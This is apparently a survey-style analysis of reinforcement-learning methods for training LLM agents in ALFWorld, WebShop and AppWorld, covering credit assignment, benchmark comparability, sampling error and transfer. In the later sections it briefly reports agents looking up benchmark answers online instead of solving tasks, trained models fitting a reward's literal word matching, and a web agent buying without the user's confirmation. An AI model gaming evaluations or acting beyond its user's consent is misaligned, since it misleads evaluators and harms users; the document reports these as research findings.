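From the results page, the agent needs three actions to succeed: open the shirt, select the size and buy. From the shirt's page it needs two. With γ = 0.9, opening the shirt earns

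0.9² − 0.9³ = 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081.

Going back to the results page subtracts the same 0.081, so the agent can't accumulate reward by moving back and forth. Selecting the wrong size subtracts 0.81 because both runs that selected it failed. In the real shop the agent could still correct the size before buying, but the graph contains only routes that some run took.

| Action | GRPO | GiGPO, same-node part | G2PO, change in value | RewardFlow, reward |
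|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right shirt, later succeeds | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.225 | +0.081 |
| Opens the right shirt, later fails | −0.77 | −0.77 | +0.225 | +0.081 |
| Opens an unsuitable product | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.375 | −0.729 |
| Selects the right size | +1.29 | +0.82 | +0.400 | +0.090 |
| Selects the wrong size | −0.77 | −1.22 | −0.600 | −0.810 |

The table leaves out discounting for GiGPO and G2PO. The columns use different scales, and G2PO and RewardFlow rescale these numbers before training, so the signs matter more than the sizes.

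### Related methods

GraphGPO, from Cheng and colleagues, also uses the shortest distance to success, but it scores an action only by the distance that remains afterwards. The result is nearly the same as RewardFlow's because both methods compare actions that start from the same node, so the starting distance cancels out. The main difference is that RewardFlow gives dead ends a potential of 0, while GraphGPO treats them as one step farther from success than the farthest node that can reach it, to avoid discouraging exploration too strongly.

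GRAFT, from Yao, Fu and colleagues, calculates a node's value from the values of the nodes that follow it. This matters for nodes that few runs visited. If only one run tries a particular search, finds the right shirt and then selects the wrong size, G2PO gives that search's results page a value of 0. GRAFT gives it a positive value because other runs succeeded from a page it led to.

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change to GRPO. When several runs take the same action from the same situation with the same result, SALT replaces the action's advantages with their average. Opening the right shirt would get about +0.46 in all five runs. An action that occurs in only one run keeps its original advantage, even if that advantage is misleading. SALT defines a situation by the last three actions and observations, so it merges fewer steps than a method that uses only the current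 page.

In *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training*, Yuan, Gong and colleagues (2025) look for bottlenecks, nodes that lie on many of the shortest routes between other nodes. Their method, GEPO, gives extra weight to actions that lead to a bottleneck whose text resembles the task. The extra weight can enlarge a run's advantage at that step but can't change its sign. So if the shirt's page is a bottleneck, a failed run that opened it gets a larger penalty for that step than for routine ones, even though opening the page was correct.

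### How much the trained agents improve

The next table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each row compares GRPO with a graph-based or same-node method, using figures from a single paper. The GiGPO figures are from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 72.8% | 86.7% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| G2PO | 72.8% | 95.0% | 56.8% | 71.2% |
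| GEPO | 72.8% | 92.9% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| GraphGPO | 77.9% | 92.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| SALT | 81.8% | 85.2% | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| RewardFlow | 49.5% | 62.8% | 45.1% | 66.4% |

Every method beat GRPO in both environments, but the gains range from 2.5 to 23.8 percentage points. They depend a good deal on how well the GRPO baseline performed. SALT had the strongest baseline and the smallest gains, which are about as large as the variation between its repeated training runs.

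GEPO also had more experience to learn from, since it used 16 runs per task and G2PO used eight. When Yuan and colleagues varied this number for a 7B model in WebShop, GEPO's success rate was 78.5% with eight runs and 82.5% with 16, then fell slightly with more. With eight runs, Wang and colleagues' G2PO reached 78.3%, almost the same as GEPO. GEPO's graph calculations add about 35% to training time with 16 runs compared with GiGPO, while GraphGPO's add 0.04%.

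In AppWorld, G2PO raised a 14B model's success rate only from 24.8% to 27.6%, and GiGPO reached 25.7%. On a test set the size of AppWorld's normal one, G2PO's gain is about five tasks. A likely reason for the small gain is that runs in AppWorld seldom overlap. If most nodes contain only one or two steps, G2PO has few outcomes to average and few alternatives to compare, so its credit stays close to GRPO's. Wang and colleagues didn't test this by varying the overlap alone. The gain may also have been limited because the AppWorld training was half as long and the agent, which rarely succeeded, had few successful runs to learn from. Sampling more runs per task could test the overlap explanation, since it should increase the overlap.

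### How much of the gain comes from the reward rule?

A graph-based method usually changes several things at once. By giving GiGPO the node keys and filter from RewardFlow, Xiao Feng and colleagues could separate their effect from that of the reward rule. All three versions used Qwen2.5-3B in ALFWorld:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GiGPO | 75.2% |
| GiGPO with RewardFlow's keys and filter | 78.6% |
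| RewardFlow | 82.8% |

Of the 7.6-point gain, 3.4 points came from preparing the data better and 4.2 from the reward rule. The 4.2-point figure is uncertain because RewardFlow's results with this model had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across three training runs in the paper's main experiment.

RewardFlow's advantage also appeared in rooms that the agents hadn't seen in training. The 1.5B model solved 66.1% of the tasks in those rooms with RewardFlow, 46.9% with GiGPO and 34.6% with GRPO. The 3B model solved 55.5% with RewardFlow, only 2.6 points more than with GiGPO. The smaller model's higher score with RewardFlow suggests that the training runs differed in ways that have little to do with the reward rule.

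Graph rewards don't replace a reward for the final outcome. When Xiao Feng and colleagues trained the 3B model on graph rewards alone, it solved 7.0% of ALFWorld tasks, fewer than before training and far fewer than the 75.5% it solved with both kinds of reward. Cheng and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Removing the whole-run part of GraphGPO lowered its ALFWorld success rate from 92.7% to 91.7%. The two rules for graph rewards are similar, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

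Wang and colleagues checked more directly whether G2PO gives credit to the right actions. In 91% of ALFWorld tasks, actions on a shortest route to success got more credit on average than other actions. This test is partly circular, because the route and the credit come from the same graph. They also compared each action's credit with the success rate after that action. The correlation was 0.25 for G2PO's graph-wide comparison and 0.03 for GRPO's whole-run advantage, so G2PO's credit tracked later success better than GRPO's, but still only weakly.

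An alternative to a graph is a second model that scores each action. Xiao Feng and colleagues tested such scoring models in ALFWorld with the 1.5B model. With the best one, Selene-8B, the success rate was 48.4%, compared with 50.0% for GRPO alone.

A graph built only from failed runs can't help, because it contains no route to success. To address this, Cheng and colleagues tested dynamic sampling, which replaces a group of runs with a new one if all of them succeeded or all of them failed. For the 1.5B model, this raised GraphGPO's success rate from 92.7% to 98.4% in ALFWorld and from 78.7% to 85.7% in WebShop. GiGPO gained about as much. Dynamic sampling requires extra runs, but it helped more than switching from GiGPO to GraphGPO, which had added 1.8 points in ALFWorld and 4.8 in WebShop.

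### Measuring an agent's consistency

A graph can also show where a fixed agent makes the same decision each time and where it varies. GraphACM, the method of Ma and colleagues, compares the actions that different runs took at the same node. The agreement at a node is

S = (pairs of runs that took the same action) / (all pairs of runs that visited the node).

In the ALFWorld saltshaker task, five of the ten runs began with "look" and five went straight to countertop 1. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and each group of five contains ten agreeing pairs, so S was 20/45, or 0.44. From countertop 2 onwards, all ten runs took the same actions, so S was 1. All ten succeeded, so the disagreement at the start did no harm.

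To get one score for the task, Ma and colleagues multiply each node's agreement by the number of runs that visited it, add up the results and divide by the total number of actions across all runs. A node that only one run visited counts as zero. The calculation doesn't use the runs' outcomes, so it also works for tasks that no program can grade.

They then tested whether the score predicts success, counting a task as solved if at least five of its ten runs succeeded. They again measured accuracy with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of solved from unsolved tasks.

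| Environment | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.907 | 0.962 | 0.922 |
| AppWorld | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.754 |
| WebShop | 0.718 | 0.636 | 0.664 |

The average is 0.811. Asking the model whether each run had succeeded and how confident it was gave 0.769, and the best of six other consistency measures gave 0.729. Most of the advantage over asking the model comes from ALFWorld. In WebShop, asking worked about as well for Qwen and Gemma.

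The high figures for ALFWorld may partly reflect the length of the runs, which averaged 46 to 48 steps on unsolved tasks and 15 to 23 on solved ones. A run counts only once at each node it visits, but all its actions count in the total, so revisiting nodes lowers the score even if the runs agree. The comparison did not include the number of steps alone as a measure.

### Why an agent can be consistently wrong

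How often two runs agree depends on how the agent spreads its choices, regardless of whether those choices are good. If the agent chooses each action a at a node with probability p(a), two independent runs choose the same action there with probability Σ p(a)², which equals 1 when the agent always does the same thing. An agent that always treats "navy" as a match for "blue" would be perfectly consistent, but would fail every request where the reward formula doesn't accept navy.

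In WebShop, an agent's failed runs are likely to resemble one another. Ma and colleagues suggest that its short episodes follow a fixed pattern of searching, opening a product, selecting options and buying, so even failed runs can take similar steps. In ALFWorld, an agent that hasn't reached the goal must keep acting until the step limit, so its runs have many more chances to diverge. Some WebShop requests that a model never fulfilled had high consistency scores, so Ma and colleagues warn against relying on consistency alone to let an agent take actions with serious consequences.

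## Can scores from different papers be compared?

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Published success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GRPO range from 49.5% to 81.8% in ALFWorld and from 45.1% to 72.2% in WebShop. Both ranges are wider than any improvement the graph-based methods achieved over GRPO. The difference between a new method's score in one paper and GRPO's score in another may therefore come mostly from differences in set-up.

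Even a single table can mix results from different experiments. Wang and colleagues list ALFWorld success rates for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the same model after GRPO, and Gemini-2.5-Pro. All three are identical to the rates that Lang Feng and colleagues published in 2025. New runs would be very unlikely to reproduce all three to the decimal, so Wang and colleagues probably reused the old results.

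### Settings that change a score

| Setting | Values in use | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| List of valid actions | Shown or not | ALFWorld, untrained Qwen2.5-7B: 11.5% with the list, 0.02% without |
| Step limit | ALFWorld: 10, 25 or 50; WebShop: 10, 15 or 30 | ALFWorld, RewardFlow: 75.5% with 25 steps, 82.8% with 50 steps and longer training |
| History in the prompt | A few past steps, or all of them | AppWorld, GPT-4.1: 45.8% with recent steps, 56.0% with all |
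| Worked examples | None to several | ALFWorld, PaLM-540B: 48% to 71%, depending on the examples |
| Length of a reply | 512 to 4,096 tokens | No separate measurement |
| Hidden reasoning | On or off | No separate measurement |
| Test set | AppWorld: normal or challenge | Pu and colleagues' 14B model: 83.2% and 66.1% |

The 10-step limits come from a training recipe by Infini AI Lab. The bathroom game that Shridhar and colleagues printed took nine commands, one of them wasted, so an ALFWorld agent limited to 10 steps has almost no steps left for searching.

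The limit on reply length matters because the model usually writes its reasoning before its action. If the reasoning is too long, the reply ends before the action and the agent wastes a step. Wang and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per reply in WebShop, and Ma and colleagues allowed 1,024, with hidden reasoning switched off. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) allowed 4,096. Its harness also keeps all earlier observations and actions but removes earlier reasoning.

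Some settings that affect scores are easy to overlook. *ADaPT* tested WebShop with three and with ten products per search page, and the ReAct agent did worse with ten because it had more products to compare.

Together, such settings can make a large difference. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system that automatically revises an agent's harness, reports that WebShop performance rose from 60% to a peak of 76%. The revisions mainly stopped the agent from looping between searches and result pages, while a new tool for matching colours had no effect. Luck probably contributed to the peak, since it is the best result from a series of revisions and the test had only 100 sessions. The researchers call WebShop the noisiest benchmark in their suite.

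### Different tests with the same name

*Model What Matters* (2026) used WebShop's standard set of 500 test requests, but Ma and colleagues used only the first 200. *THREAD* (2024), which introduced a prompting method, used 100. It reported a success rate one percentage point, or one successful purchase, higher than that of a rival method called RAP.

Papers usually report ALFWorld results on the standard sets of seen or unseen tasks. In *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) instead used 1,304 episodes and their own split between seen and unseen. They kept two of the six types of chore and one of the four kinds of room out of training, so "unseen" in their results doesn't mean the same as in the standard unseen set, which contains only familiar types of chore.

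The wording of ALFWorld's commands also varies. Jang and colleagues' prompt includes "put" and "toggle", while Wang and colleagues show the reply "You move the cup 1 to the microwave 1." Either the two teams used different versions of the game or Jang and colleagues' harness translates the commands. An agent given a list of valid commands can copy the current wording, but one without the list could do everything right until the last step and then fail because of one word.

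### WebShop's small catalogue

WebShop loads only 1,000 products by default so that it starts faster, according to its installation instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Researchers have to change a setting to load all 1.18 million.

*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) both report using WebShop's small catalogue. The second paper used verl-agent, the harness that Lang Feng and colleagues released with GiGPO. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues also used verl-agent but don't give the size of their catalogue.

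The small shop is probably easier. A search returns up to 50 products, a twentieth of the small catalogue, so the results are much more likely to include the product the customer described than they are in the full shop. But the small shop also has fewer substitutes that could earn the full reward. Running the same agent in both shops would measure the difference, but no one seems to have published such a test.

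The requests may differ too. If the 1,000 products were a random sample of the full catalogue, only about ten of the 12,087 requests written by workers would describe one of them (12,087 × 1,000 / 1,181,436). Yet *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* used 3,100 separate tasks with the small catalogue. A program probably generated many of them, which would also explain the request for a tuxedo shirt with "needle sleeve" in one of Lang Feng and colleagues' prompts. Scores on generated requests are weaker evidence of how well an agent understands the way customers write.

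### A large model at 17% and a small one at 42%

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a WebShop success rate of 17.2% for Qwen3.5-397B. In October, Ma and colleagues reported 42.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with less than a tenth as many parameters.

| | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | verl-agent | verl-agent |
| Step limit | 15 | 30 |
| Reply limit | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
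| Hidden reasoning | Not stated | Off |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Requests | Not stated | First 200 test requests |
| Catalogue | Not stated | Not stated |
| Repetitions | "3 random seeds" | Ten attempts per request |

The larger model's low task score suggests that it often bought nothing. Full successes contributed 17.2 of its 27.6 points, and the other 10.4 came from imperfect purchases, which met only part of the request. In the 2022 tests, the fixed rule of buying the first result earned about 40 points per imperfect purchase. If the larger model earned the same average, about 26% of its episodes ended in an imperfect purchase (10.4 / 40) and about 57% ended with no purchase. It would then have succeeded in about 40% of the episodes in which it bought something (17.2 / 43.2), nearly the same as the smaller model's overall rate.

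This is a rough estimate, and the requests on which the model bought nothing may have been harder than the rest. The 15-step limit could have kept the model from finishing, as could replies that broke off before the action. The step limit may not be the only cause, because Qwen3.8-27B needed only 10.5 steps on average with a limit of 30.

ALFWorld provides a partial check, because both teams allowed 50 steps and 512 tokens per reply there. The larger model solved 71.9% of tasks and the smaller one 80.5%, a gap of about 9 points, against 25 in WebShop. The newer model may be somewhat better at such tasks, and the tighter limits in WebShop may explain much of the rest of the gap there.

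The papers don't contain enough information to work out how much the model, the limits, the requests and the catalogue each contribute to the gap. Running Qwen3.5-397B again with limits of 30 steps and 1,024 tokens would show how much the limits matter.

### Sampling error

Some differences between scores are due to chance. If an agent has a success rate of p on n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

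margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Test | Success rate | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unseen rooms | 80% | 134 | ±6.8 points |
| WebShop, all test requests | 43% | 500 | ±4.3 points |
| WebShop, first 200 | 43% | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| WebShop, 100 requests | 43% | 100 | ±9.7 points |

The margin of error for the difference between two scores is larger than for either score alone. For two ALFWorld agents with success rates around 80%, each with a margin of 6.8 points, it is √(6.8² + 6.8²), or about 10 points. If both agents attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison can detect smaller differences because both had the same easy and hard tasks. But readers can make this comparison only if the papers publish a result for every task.

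The formula treats the tasks as a sample of all the similar tasks the researchers could have used, so repeating the same tasks narrows the margin of error less than adding new ones. Ma and colleagues ran 134 tasks ten times each, and using all 1,340 attempts as n would give a margin of only 2.1 points. If half of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, the correct margin is about 5 points. For their AUROC figures, Ma and colleagues avoided this mistake by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts.

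AppWorld's normal test set has 168 tasks, made up of 56 scenarios with three variants each. An agent that misunderstands one variant will often misunderstand the other two, so three related tasks provide less information than three unrelated ones. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 2ρ). This factor ranges from 1 at ρ = 0 to 1.73 at ρ = 1, where the margin is the same as if the test had only 56 tasks.

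The results for gpt-oss-120b in *DRACO* give a rough estimate of ρ. The model's successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, and ρ was between 0.30 and 0.64, depending on how the 29 tasks it solved outside the scenarios it completed were distributed. The correct margin for its 44% success rate is therefore between 9.5 and 11.3 points, compared with 7.5 points from the simple formula.

The ALFWorld margin is probably too small for a similar reason, since the 134 unseen tasks appear to take place in only four rooms.

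### Repeated evaluation and repeated training

A score such as "78.6 ± 1.8" can come from two different procedures. In *repeated evaluation*, researchers train one model and test it several times, so the spread shows how much the score varies because the model's output is random. In *repeated training*, they train several models from the same starting point and test each one, so the spread also reflects chance events during training, such as which tasks the model happened to solve early.

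Researchers need to repeat the training with each method to show that one method is better than another. Otherwise, the better score may come from one lucky training run, and testing the same model again would not reveal this.

The GiGPO agent that used RewardFlow's node keys and filter scored 78.6 ± 1.8. This result comes from a single training run evaluated three times on the same 128 tasks, of which the agent solved 104, 99 and 99. The main RewardFlow results also come from repeated evaluation of trained models, so their standard deviations don't measure how much another training run might differ. Wang and colleagues average over "3 random seeds", the numbers that start a program's random choices, but don't say whether they repeated the training or only the evaluation.

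Neither kind of spread includes the sampling error from the choice of tasks. Jang and colleagues report that their agent scored 72.05% in familiar ALFWorld settings, with a 95% interval of ±0.62 points over five seeds. Even if they had tested it on all 1,304 episodes, the formula above would give a margin of ±2.4 points.

### What a paper should report

For others to use a score, a paper should report at least the following:

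- the exact model, and whether it used hidden reasoning
- the version of the environment, including ALFWorld's command wording and, for WebShop, the size of the catalogue and the source of the requests
- the test set, with the number of tasks and the rule for choosing any subset
- the full prompt, including any worked examples or list of valid actions, and how much history it contains
- the limits on steps, prompt length and reply length, and how many attempts ran into each limit
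- the temperature and the number of attempts per task
- the success rate under the full completion test, with any partial-credit score listed separately
- the result of every attempt at every task, with AppWorld's variants grouped by scenario
- the number of separate training runs, the number of evaluations of each trained model, and which of these the error bars describe
- which baseline figures come from new runs and which from earlier papers

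## What do the scores say about agents outside these environments?

Even a well-documented score measures only how an agent performs in one simulated kitchen, shop or set of apps. Someone who wants to use the agent would rather know how it performs in a real shop or with unfamiliar software. The most direct way to find out is to train an agent in one environment and test it somewhere else.

### The first transfer tests

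Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld for this purpose. In 2020 they moved BUTLER from the text games to the camera-based simulator without further training. There, an object detector turned each image into a sentence in ALFWorld's format, and a controller turned each command into robot movements. BUTLER's success rate in unseen rooms fell with every step towards realistic conditions:

| Test | Success |
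|---|---|
| Text games | 35% |
| Simulator with perfect perception and movement | 26% |
| Simulator with the learned object detector | 10% |
| The same, with goals in people's own words | 3% |

Training in text still had an advantage over training in the simulator, but only in unseen rooms. In a separate experiment with perfect perception and movement, agents trained only in text solved 34.3% of the tasks in unseen simulator rooms, compared with 23.1% for agents trained in the simulator. In familiar rooms, the text-trained agents did worse, solving 27.1% compared with 33.6%. The researchers had expected the advantage in unseen rooms when they built the text games.

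In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested their WebShop agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites with 100 of the test requests, and scored the purchases by hand using WebShop's reward formula.

| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation learning | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| Average human shoppers | 50.0% | 65% | 40% |

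The trained agents did almost as well on Amazon as in WebShop, while the fixed rule and the human shoppers did much better on Amazon, probably because Amazon's search engine is better. The trained agents still beat the fixed rule by six to eight points on Amazon, but with only 100 requests, that lead could easily be due to chance. On eBay they beat it by 14 points.

The live test also stayed close to WebShop, whose own products came from Amazon. A program converted the live pages into WebShop's simple format, so the agents faced new products and a new search engine but used the same interface.

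### Training in one environment, testing in another

More recent experiments train and test agents in environments that have less in common. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning in one of five environments at a time, then tested each trained model in all five. The table gives some of the average scores out of 100. In SearchQA, agents answer questions using a search engine, and BabyAI is a simple grid world.

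| Trained on | ALFWorld score | WebShop score | Average change in the other four environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.6 | 28.6 | – |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 34.3 | +3.1 |
| WebShop | 24.1 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 16.8 | 47.1 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | 28.1 | 10.3 | −3.2 |

Training on ALFWorld raised the agent's score there by 65 points and its scores elsewhere by about three. Training on SearchQA transferred best to WebShop. The untrained model tended to paste the whole request into WebShop's search bar, but in SearchQA the agent had learned to search for key details. Training on BabyAI made the agent worse at WebShop. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI's list of available actions, which the agent came to depend on during training, so that it struggled to write valid actions without the list.

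*Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports that training an agent in one environment lowered its success in the other. After training in ALFWorld, its Llama-3.1-8B agent improved by 47 points there, but its WebShop success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training in WebShop cut ALFWorld success from 25.8% to 10.8%. The different model may explain part of the disagreement with Xi and colleagues. The agent had also just learned WebShop in a short first round of training, so the ALFWorld training may have erased recent, fragile learning. The losses were smaller when the researchers started from a model that had first imitated recorded attempts in both environments (success fell from 38.3% to 30.5% in WebShop and from 21.9% to 17.0% in ALFWorld).

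Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid, preserved the agent's other skills better than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. The researchers think this is because Sokoban gives the agent more to read and requires more planning. To test the first part of that explanation, they added irrelevant text to ALFWorld's observations in about half of the training attempts. WebShop success after training was 23.8%, up from 15.2% without the added text but still well below its level before training.

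In a third experiment, from *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a 1.5B model trained on ALFWorld with GRPO solved 66.7% of the tasks in unseen rooms but only 5.7% of WebShop requests. A version that also learned to predict the results of its actions solved 76.3% and 10.8%, and its WebShop task score was 44.8, compared with 13.2 for the first model. A fixed rule of buying the first result did about as well in 2022, with a task score of 45.6 and a success rate of 9.6%. The second model may therefore have learned little more about shopping than to finish by buying something.

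Richer training environments may transfer somewhat better. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), training on customer-support tasks in a simulated company raised a model's score on Toolathlon, a test with 108 long tasks in 32 applications, from 18.8% to 25.6%. The test tasks were very different from the training tasks, but the gain of about seven points is not far above the average gains that Xi and colleagues measured.

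### From familiar apps to unfamiliar ones

Agents trained on AppWorld seem to retain more of their skill on other tests of tool use. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on either AppWorld or FTRL, another test in which agents call tools over several turns. FTRL's score combines choosing the right tools with completing the task.

| Trained on | AppWorld | FTRL |
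|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 57.2 | 35.7 |
| FTRL | 53.0 | 38.9 |

Qwen scored only three or four points lower when trained on the other benchmark. However, the comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so some of the 53.0% may reflect ability Qwen had before this training.

AppWorld's challenge set provides another check because its tasks use unfamiliar apps. After GRPO training, the larger Qwen3.5-9B solved 70.8% of the normal tasks and 61.2% of the challenge tasks. Models working only from a prompt had similar drops, from 70.2% to 63.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 70.8% to 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The harness probably lowered these models' scores, since the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 scored far higher in *DRACO*. Still, the trained model's drop is no larger than harder tasks would explain, so its skill doesn't appear to be limited to the apps it practised on.

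A researcher who compares training methods only on the normal tasks can choose one that copes worse with new apps. One method that Fang and colleagues tested, MatchTIR, rewards an agent for making the same calls as a reference solution. With the 4B model, it beat GRPO by almost 11 points on the normal tasks (69.1% to 58.3%) but lost by about three on the challenge tasks (54.0% to 56.8%). The MatchTIR agent averaged 21 calls on the challenge tasks, compared with 32 for GRPO. It had learned to try fewer things, which helps with familiar functions but hurts with unfamiliar ones.

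Finding more of the right functions also doesn't guarantee that an agent will complete more tasks. *ToolSearcher* (2026) used AppWorld as an outside test for 7B agents trained to select tools. An agent trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, found 41% of the functions it needed, compared with 26% for a simpler multi-turn baseline, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (12.3% against 13.3%).

The challenge set changes the apps and the tasks together, so it can't measure the effect of a new app alone. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) measured that effect for agents that operate a phone through its screen. It kept the kinds of task from AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, and replaced the apps with others of the same type. The average success rate of 11 agents fell from 38.7% to 27.3%. Scores fell most for models that had done well on the original apps, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's fell by 29 points.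 Some of the new apps may be harder to operate, but that wouldn't explain why the strongest models' scores fell most.

Real software also changes after an agent has learned it. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, imitated this in a small sandbox. They renamed tools, changed what a familiar tool does, returned results in new formats and made calls fail without an error message. Qwen2.5-7B agents trained by imitation and those trained by reinforcement learning both scored close to perfect in the unchanged sandbox and did worse after the changes. AppWorld's challenge set adds new apps but doesn't change how functions from the training tasks work.

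### Other explanations for a high score

An agent may have learned the wording of its training environment. *AgentRefine* (2025) tested this by rewording ALFWorld's commands in five ways without changing their meaning. The success rates of AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, two models trained on ALFWorld, fell by about 26 and 30 percentage points. The success rate of a Llama model not trained on ALFWorld hardly changed (22.4% originally and 21.4% on average), so the new wording was not harder in itself. *AgentRM* (2025) reports nearly the same figures and suggests that the trained models had memorized which command goes with which text.

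Results in ALFWorld's unseen rooms partly address this worry. Trained agents do well there even though the layouts are new, so they can't just be repeating solutions to particular games. They also handle harder tasks than they trained on. When Xi and colleagues trained a 3B model only on the easier ALFWorld tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 8.0 to 82.0. But both tests use the same commands and stock phrases as training, so these results don't rule out that the agents depend on familiar wording.

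*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a more precise test that uses three altered versions of ALFWorld. One moves the objects, another changes the conditions a command needs to work, and the third adds objects that are easy to confuse with the target. Because each version changes only one thing, a lower score indicates a particular weakness.

Following a fixed route is another possible shortcut. The script by Chen and Chen that solved every unseen game took 9.7 steps on average. It works because ALFWorld puts the same kinds of object in the same kinds of place from room to room, and a trained agent can learn that pattern too. Knowing where cups usually are also helps in a real kitchen, but the pattern there will be less regular.

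An agent following a learned route might pay little attention to the results of its actions. To test this, Chen and Chen made 30% of otherwise successful object-handling commands fail, with the usual reply "Nothing happens". Their trained 7B agent should have repeated the command, but did so in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of the games, down from 91.8%, because it discovered most failures later, when its next command wasn't available. This added about seven steps per game. When given a false hint about the object's location, the agent went there first in every unseen game, and its success rate fell to 64.9%. Such events never occurred in its training, so training on them might remove much of the weakness.

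A third possibility is that a model's pretraining data included solved tasks, since the environments are public. Fang and colleagues similarly suggest that the proprietary models that do well on AppWorld's normal set may have been trained on text about related apps and examples of tool use.

Agents with internet access can look up answers during a test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found agents searching for a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of solving its tasks. ALFWorld and WebShop have no command for reaching the internet, but a model could still have learned the answers in training.

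AppWorld's tests on the final data offer some protection against memorization, because an agent that remembers a task still has to log in and make the right changes. They offer less when the user only asks a question, because an agent that remembered the answer, such as the number of playlists, could in principle submit it without opening Spotify.

A trained agent can fit the scoring rule better than people. The 7B model trained by Wang and colleagues succeeded on 78.3% of WebShop requests, compared with 59.6% for the human experts. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* reports 60.6% even for a 1.5B model trained with plain GRPO. These models had practised on the reward itself, which includes literal word matching. Yao and colleagues also drew the training and test requests from the same pool, and suggested separating them by product category as a harder test.

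Some of the improvement must be real, since a good purchase also requires the right product and options. Repeating the 2022 test on live sites with a current agent could show how much, because people scored the purchases in that test. If the agent still beat human shoppers, the literal word matching in WebShop's reward could not explain its lead.

### Do the scores predict other scores?

Small comparisons give little evidence that models that do better on one test usually do better on others, which we would expect if scores reflected general ability. Of the three models that Ma and colleagues ran, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest success rate in ALFWorld and the highest in AppWorld and WebShop. Of the four large models that Fang and colleagues prompted, GPT-5.5 had the highest score on AppWorld (65.1%) and the lowest on FTRL (36.5%). Three or four models are too few to estimate a correlation,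 and these models are fairly close in ability. Scores on different tests would probably rise together across a wider range of models, from small open ones to the strongest.

Real work also depends on things that an average success rate leaves out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring four of them separately: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. They tested 15 models, released over two years, on two other benchmarks and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy.

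Their measure of consistent outcomes shows what the average hides. If an agent solves a task with probability p over repeated attempts, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²,

and the overall figure is the average across tasks. Suppose two agents both have a success rate of 50%. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half, so C is 1. The second has an even chance on every task, so C is 0. A user can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

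To measure how well an agent handles changed conditions, Rabanser and colleagues divide its success rate under those conditions by its normal success rate, capping the result at 1. By this measure, Chen and Chen's trained ALFWorld agent gets 0.95 when its commands sometimes fail and 0.71 when it receives a false hint, a difference that its ordinary score of 91.8% doesn't show.

### What the tasks leave out

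In all three environments, nothing changes unless the agent acts. Nobody else moves the mug, buys the last shirt or edits the to-do list during a task, so what the agent learns at the first step stays true unless the agent itself changes it. Tasks are also short, since harnesses usually stop an agent after 15 to 100 steps, and each task starts afresh. A high score therefore provides little evidence about how an agent would handle projects that last for days, in which it has to set its own intermediate goals and deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

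Mistakes in these environments affect only the score. A WebShop agent spends no money, and it can succeed only by buying something without asking the customer first. In a real shop, buying without asking can itself be a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user.

AppWorld is a partial exception because its tests check for unwanted changes. But an agent that also pays strangers with the user's money gets the same score as one that does nothing. Rabanser and colleagues instead have a language model rate the severity of each violation as low, medium or high. They also exclude safety from their overall reliability score, because a rare disaster would barely affect an average.

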